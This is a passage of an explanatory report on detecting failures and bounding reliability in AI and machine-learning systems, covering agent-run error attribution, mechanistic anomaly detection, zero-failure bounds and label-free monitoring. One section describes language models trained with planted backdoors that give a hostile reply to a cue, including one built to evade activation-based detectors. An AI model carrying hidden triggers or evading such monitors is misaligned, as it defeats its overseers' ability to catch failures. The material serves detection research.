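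SOAP, a method that appeared in October 2026, learns from failed runs without needing labels for where each one went wrong. It first finds the main directions in which the internal states vary across all steps of these runs, much as PCA does. It then selects a band of these directions, which should mainly describe ordinary behaviour because most steps are ordinary even in a failed run. Finally, it gives a higher error score S to steps that have little of their variation within that band.

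SOAP then passes some of the suspicion back to earlier steps. Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw information from earlier text, and the strength of attention gives a rough measure w of how much a later step t depends on an earlier step i. The corrected score is

S̃ᵢ = Sᵢ + γ × (Σ wᵢₜ Sₜ / Σ wᵢₜ),

where the sums run over the steps after i, and γ sets the strength of the correction.

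Suppose four steps have scores of 1, 3, 2 and 4, so the last step looks worst. Steps 3 and 4 depend on step 2 with weights of 0.8 and 0.6. The weighted average of their scores is (0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 4) / 1.4 = 2.86. If γ is 0.6, step 2's score rises from 3 to 4.7, while the last step's score stays at 4 because nothing depends on it. Step 3's score reaches at most 4.4, so SOAP identifies step 2 as the source of the failure.

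Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues measured how often each method identified the exact step that introduced the decisive error. All results below use the same 9-billion-parameter language model.

| Failed runs | OAT | SOAP | Best prompted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically generated | 16.7% | 47.6% | 39.7% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | 10.1% | 34.5% | 21.8% |
| CORRECT-Error | 56.5% | 61.8% | 59.9% |
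| TraceElephant, CaptainAgent | 15.4% | 35.7% | 23.3% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 18.8% | 23.2% | 20.3% |

SOAP beat OAT on all five sets, on some by a wide margin. It also beat a method trained on labelled errors that researchers had inserted into runs. On the last set, though, a prompted method reached 28.3% when it used GPT-4o instead of the smaller model.

These results do not show how much of the improvement came from learning from failures. SOAP's band of directions mostly describes ordinary steps, which successful runs also contain. The researchers also used labelled errors in a separate validation set to choose the band, the layers of the language model and γ. For the automatically generated Who&When runs, this set contained about 25 runs. Before the attention correction, accuracy on the automatically generated runs was 39.2% with the chosen band and 12.2% with every direction.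 On the hand-crafted runs, the choice made little difference (33.3% against 31.0%). A developer with no labelled errors might therefore do much worse on some kinds of task.

The attention correction raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on the first set but only from 61.4% to 61.8% on CORRECT-Error. Developers may not need many real failures to use SOAP, because it still reached 46.6% on the automatically generated runs when the researchers replaced the reference runs with ones generated by GPT-4o.

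### Flagging unusual internal computation

A model can also give an ordinary-looking answer for an unusual reason. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for these cases by comparing the model's internal computation with examples of trusted behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) credits the proposal to Christiano (2022) and notes that a developer might detect an unusual mechanism without being able to explain what it does. But researchers would first need better ways of dividing a network into separate mechanisms.

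As with unusual inputs, an unusual mechanism does not necessarily mean a failure, and a model can also fail while using its usual ones.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) provides an early test. The researchers trained "quirky" models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice but to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. Using no examples of the faulty behaviour, they fitted a Gaussian to signals from the models' layers on Alice's easy questions. They then used Mahalanobis distance to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's.

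However, every trusted question in it mentioned Alice, so a detector could succeed just by noticing that her name was missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, gave each character 16 names instead of one and used different names for training and testing. Detection became harder on most tasks and much harder on many.

The experiments tested many detectors on two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Arithmetic was the easiest subject, with average AUROCs from 0.86 to 0.97 across operations. On Llama, the averages for five other subjects were between 0.42 and 0.53, close to chance, partly because Llama had not properly learned the faulty behaviour for three of them, so there was little to detect. It had learned the behaviour for the other two, city populations and judging the sentiment of a text, but the detectors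 still did badly. Adding unlabelled test data helped modestly, but no detector worked across all models and tasks.

A newer method has produced much better results, though on a different kind of test. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how each change affects the model's loss on each output. The loss is higher when the model assigns the output a lower probability. If two outputs depend on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. A new output gets a high anomaly score when its loss has a low average correlation with the losses of trusted examples.

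Suppose three weight changes alter a trusted example's loss by +2, −1 and −1. If they alter a new output's loss by +4, −2 and −2, the correlation is 1, which suggests a shared mechanism. If they alter it by 0, +1 and −1, the correlation is 0. Keenan and colleagues expect hidden behaviour to show this second pattern, because to leave normal performance intact it has to rely mostly on weight changes that hardly affect normal answers.

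The tests used language models that researchers had trained to give a fixed hostile reply to a particular cue. The new method's AUROC was between 0.98 and 1.00, while Mahalanobis distance on the models' internal activity ranged from 0.55 to 0.97. One model was built to be hard for detectors that read internal activity, and on that model the new method scored 1.00 and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.66.

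These planted behaviours are simpler than the failures that most worry developers. A fixed hostile sentence differs greatly from a normal answer, so a high score may partly reflect the unusual output, not just the mechanism behind it. Keenan and colleagues report that their method also separated the different characters' mechanisms in quirky models, which is closer to the harder problem of detecting the failures that worry developers most.

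The method takes more computation than reading the model's internal activity once, so its proposed use is to check alarms from a monitor that needs less. It also needs trusted examples in which both the answer and the way the model reached it are normal. Detection declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the planted behaviour, but a developer may struggle to confirm that the other 95% are normal.

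## What reliability can be claimed after few or no observed failures?

A developer may run a system and its monitor for months without seeing a failure. This record limits how often the system can fail, but it can't show that the failure rate is zero. The limit depends on the number of runs and on whether future runs will resemble them.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails on a share θ of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − θ)^n. A high failure rate makes a long clean record unlikely, so we can rule out any θ for which this chance is below 5%. The largest rate left is the 95% upper limit:

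upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 failure-free runs, the limit is 0.99%. A limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 failure-free runs, and a limit of one in a million requires about three million. If failures occur, more runs are needed to support the same limit. A limit of 1% requires 299 runs with no failures, 473 with one failure or 628 with two.

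The 95% means that if many developers calculated limits this way, at most 5% of the limits would be below the true failure rate of the developer's system. This is different from a 95% probability that a particular system's failure rate is below its limit, which would require a prior judgement about the system.

The calculation treats each run as drawn independently and at random from real operating conditions. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define a model's failure rate by weighting each input by how often it occurs in operation. Three hundred runs without failure on dry roads are therefore little evidence of reliability in rain. Guerin and colleagues assume in their experiments that the test data represent operating conditions, but warn that this assumption would need "strong justifications"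 in practice.

Related runs also provide less evidence than independent ones. If 300 images come from ten drives, and the images from each drive tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to ten runs than 300. The limit for ten runs is 26%. A developer who retrains the system after a failure should restart the count, because the retrained system is a new one.

### The miss rate and undetected failures

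The same formula applies to a monitor, with test failures in place of runs and misses in place of failures. If a monitor catches all 20 failures in a test, the upper limit on its miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. If it catches 19 of them, the limit is 22%. Perfect results on smaller tests give even higher limits, 26% for the ten failures of the chair-pushing robot and 53% for the four faults at Hope Creek.

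The rate of undetected failures is the residual hazard from earlier, the failure rate times the miss rate, so a developer with 300 clean runs and 20 caught failures can multiply the two limits:

0.99% × 13.9% ≈ 0.14%

Each limit has at most a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low is at most 10%, and the joint confidence is at least 90%. For a joint confidence of 95%, the developer could calculate each limit at 97.5% confidence, which raises the result to 0.21%.

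Reaching 0.14% at 90% confidence from failure-free runs alone would take nearly 1,700 runs. The multiplication needs almost 1,400 fewer because it also uses the 20 test failures, but this holds only if those failures represent the ones that will happen in operation.

They often don't. The 300 runs contained no failures, so the 20 must have come from somewhere else, such as a simulator, an older version of the system or artificial haze. Suppose they represent only a share c of future failures, and the monitor may miss all the others. The limit on undetected failures becomes

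0.99% × [13.9% × c + (1 − c)]

With c = 80%, the figure is 0.31%, more than twice the original. With c = 0, it is 0.99%, the same as without the monitor. Testing the monitor on more failures of the same kind would reduce the 13.9% but would not change c.

Bensalem and colleagues consider it realistic to aim for this kind of claim, that the error rate is below some limit with a stated confidence, for a learned model with a monitor. They propose grouping a network's past decisions into boxes according to its internal features, then calculating a limit for each box. Boxes with few decisions give weak limits. For example, a box with 30 correct decisions and no errors has a limit of 9.5%, and even that requires examples that the developer did not use to draw the box. They left combining the limits into one for the whole system to future work.

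### Estimating accuracy without labels

Operating logs may contain failures that nobody has recognised, because checking each output takes time or the right answer arrives late. For example, a bank may learn about card fraud only days or weeks after a payment (Solozobov, 2026, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*). Developers would like to estimate accuracy in the meantime.

One approach uses the classifier's confidence. If its probabilities were calibrated, its average confidence would equal its accuracy, but networks are often overconfident in new conditions. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, instead use confidence to set a cut-off:

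1. On labelled data from familiar conditions, find the confidence level t for which the share of examples below t equals the classifier's error rate.
2. In new conditions, use the share of unlabelled examples below t as the estimated error rate.

Suppose a sign classifier is wrong on 10% of familiar images, and its confidence is below 0.7 on 10% of all familiar images. If its confidence is below 0.7 on 25% of images from a new city, its estimated accuracy there is 75%. Across several kinds of change, estimates made this way were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

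A single cut-off works less well when a classifier is overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) fit a separate correction for each class. They tested 197 changes in conditions, which were mostly artificial corruptions of small photographs but also included skin images from seven other collections. Making one existing method class-specific reduced the average gap between estimated and true accuracy from 4.45 to 2.93 percentage points. But in a test with only the two rarest classes of photograph, the gap was still 21.7 points. An average gap of three points would also be far too large for checking a failure rate near 1%.

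Confidence is especially unreliable on inputs far from the training data. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) counts such inputs as errors and uses confidence to estimate performance only on the rest, which improved the estimates.

These methods need assumptions about what has changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a common one, that the mix of inputs may change but the probability of each answer for a given input stays the same. Garg and colleagues prove that without some such assumption, no one could determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data, even if they knew the old distribution of inputs and answers and the new distribution of inputs exactly.

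For example, suppose a vibration test is positive for 90% of faulty machines and 10% of healthy ones, and a classifier calls a machine faulty whenever the test is positive. At first 20% of machines are faulty, so 26% of tests are positive and the classifier is 90% accurate. Later, half the tests are positive. There are at least two explanations:

- Faults have become more common, but the test responds to faulty and healthy machines as before. Half the machines are now faulty, and accuracy is still 90%.
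- Each test result means the same as before, with a fault behind 69% of positive results and 3% of negative ones. Accuracy has fallen to 83%.

The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so no method can give the right accuracy for both.

An estimate must also fail if the right answers change but the inputs don't. Suppose a country changes the meaning of a road sign overnight. The classifier is now wrong on every photograph of that sign, but the photographs look the same and it gives the same answers with the same confidence, so any estimate based on these stays the same.

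Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 card transactions by changing which ones counted as fraud without changing the transactions themselves. The monitoring signals never detected this change, although they detected every change that affected the inputs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) likewise found that all its signals changed by exactly zero. Both results are logically necessary, since repeating a calculation on unchanged data gives the same answer. The concern is that developers seldom check for such changes. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, found only two sources that monitored the relationship between inputs and correct answers.

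### Detecting a harmful drop

Developers may not need an exact accuracy figure if they can detect when performance becomes unacceptable. Checking every day with an ordinary statistical test would eventually produce a false alarm. A sequential test limits the chance of ever raising one, however often developers check. The version in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) uses labelled operating data. It calculates an upper limit on the original error rate and a lower limit, valid at all times simultaneously, on the average error rate since deployment. The test raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance.

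*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for new labels by training a second model to predict where the first makes large errors. The test tracks how often the predicted error is high. The false alarm limit holds if cases with a high predicted error but a low true error do not become more common after deployment. Unfamiliar but harmless conditions could break this assumption, just as the crumpled towel caused false alarms in robot monitors.

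The researchers created artificial changes by leaving most examples of certain groups out of the training data and gradually bringing them back. The test detected 83% of the harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. In a more realistic experiment, they trained income classifiers on census data from individual US states in 2014 and applied them to other states and years. Only 1.9% of alarms were false, but the test detected 48% of harmful changes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes another label-free test, which uses disagreement between models. The test's guarantees also depend on assumptions, and its detection rate varied noticeably between repetitions.

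A few labels can replace these assumptions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to guess the missing labels, then use real labels to correct for its mistakes:

estimated error = average guessed error on unlabelled cases + average of (true error − guessed error) on labelled cases

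If the guessed error rate is 6% on the unlabelled cases and 5% on the labelled ones, where the true rate is 9%, the estimate is 6% + (9% − 5%) = 10%. A poor second model makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, so the false alarm limit holds however bad the guesses are.

In one experiment, researchers gradually added noise to photographs, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The average error rate crossed the permitted level at step 600. Their test, which used guessed labels for the unlabelled images alongside the real labels, raised an alarm at about step 760. A test that used only the labelled images raised one at about step 800, so the guessed labels sped up detection by about 40 steps. A test that used no labels never raised an alarm during the experiment, so detection here depended on the real labels. The researchers' test was still about 160 steps late, even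 with a fairly loose limit of 25% on the chance of a false alarm.

### How failure data enter failure-free studies

Limits on a miss rate also assume that the test failures were not used to build the monitor. Researchers may truthfully report that they trained a detector only on normal data even though they used failures to make other decisions.

Tuning is a common example. Cao and colleagues got their best reported AUROCs for the maze robot by trying up to 192 combinations of settings per detector.

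Choosing the best of many results can make a useless method look good. Suppose 20 detectors score runs at random, and each is tested on ten failures and ten successes. Each has an expected AUROC of 0.5, but if their scores are independent, the best of the 20 will average about 0.75. The effect was probably much smaller for Cao and colleagues, who had thousands of samples. Their simplest detector, with only three possible settings, reached 0.959 in the maze, close to the 0.968 reached by the detector with 192 possible settings.

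Failures can also influence the choice of model or threshold. They influenced FIPER's window lengths and may have influenced the adjusted threshold at Hope Creek. They also influence the choice when someone picks the best of several published detectors by its score on the same failures.

The limits of a test set are harder to notice. Cao and colleagues tested the maze robot only with problems, such as camera noise, for which its monitor already had a checker. The test therefore shows that the monitor can detect faults its designers had thought of, but it is much weaker evidence that the monitor can detect other faults.

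### A clean test

Using failures for tuning is sensible when a developer has them, as long as other failures remain for the test. A clean protocol for a monitor that is supposed to need only normal data would be:

1. Choose the features, detector, settings and threshold rule using normal data alone, and write them down before looking at any failures. Keep all the data from one run together when dividing the data.
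2. Keep whole types of failure for the final test. If the developer uses some failures for tuning, the test should include types that played no part in it.
3. Run the test once and include every eligible run, even those that look odd afterwards.
4. Report the number of failures and misses for each type, the number of safe runs and false alarms, and an interval for each rate.
5. If the results lead to a change in the monitor, treat those failures as development data and collect new ones for the next test.

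Normal data can still guide the choices in the first step. For instance, a developer can reject settings whose false alarm rate varies greatly between groups of safe runs. Artificial failures can help too, if the developer reports using them and tests on real ones.

Holding out whole failure types makes the test more realistic but leaves fewer independent examples of new types. Suppose a monitor catches every failure from five held-out types. Even if those types were a random sample of all possible types, the zero-failure formula would give an upper bound of 45% on the share of types it misses. Testing 100 failures of each type instead of 20 would not change that figure.

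### What prior evidence can add

The zero-failure bound ignores everything except the test runs. A developer may also have simulations, records of similar systems or a design that makes some failures impossible. Bayesian methods include this knowledge as a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each failure rate was before the test. After n clean runs, the updated distribution is

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × (1 − θ)^n

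If every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand, 300 clean runs give a 95% limit of 0.99%, almost the same as the limit given earlier. A Beta(1, 1000) prior is equivalent to starting with equal plausibility and then seeing 999 clean runs. With this prior, the limit is already 0.30% before the test, and the 300 real runs lower it to 0.23%, so most of the claim comes from the prior.

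This is the main objection to Bayesian reliability claims. The prior may be reasonable if the 999 runs come from real experience with a nearly identical system. If they only express an engineer's optimism, the resulting number is precise but reflects that optimism. Retraining makes the problem worse because the new network may fail in ways the old one did not.

Conservative Bayesian inference reduces the reliance on a detailed prior. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that assessors find it hard to express all their beliefs, and only those beliefs, as a full distribution. In the conservative approach, assessors specify the prior only partially, and the method finds the most pessimistic result consistent with what they specified.

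In a simple version, an assessor has confidence φ that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, and wants to claim that it is at most 1%. The worst prior puts probability φ at exactly 0.1% and the rest just above 1%. After n clean runs, the confidence in the claim is at least

φ × 0.999^n / [φ × 0.999^n + (1 − φ) × 0.99^n]

| Prior confidence in a rate of at most 0.1% | Confidence in a rate of at most 1% after 300 clean runs |
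|---|---|
| 10% | at least 63% |
| 50% | at least 94% |
| 90% | at least 99% |

The same 300 runs support very different claims depending on the prior, so a report should show results for several priors and the evidence behind each. If the assessor wants to claim a failure rate of at most 0.1%, the guaranteed confidence stays at φ however many clean runs there are, because the worst prior then puts the remaining probability just above 0.1%, where clean runs are almost as likely as at 0.1%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) applies worst-case reasoning to a related quantity, the probability that the software will keep running without failure.

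Assessors of conventional software can sometimes argue that it may contain no faults. If they assign some prior probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, a long record without failures becomes much stronger evidence of reliability, because only a perfect system is certain to produce one. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that this argument works for machine learning, because failures of learned models are so easy to find.

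Worst-case reasoning gives stranger results when runs may be related. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied this for nuclear plant safety and self-driving cars. They found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence can eventually become less confident as favourable results accumulate. In some scenarios, a record with no failures even gave less confidence than a record with some, possibly because an unreliable system can also run for a long time without failing if its runs tend to succeed or fail together, and a few scattered failures are evidence against such clustering. Each additional failure still greatly increased the amount of testing needed to support a claim.
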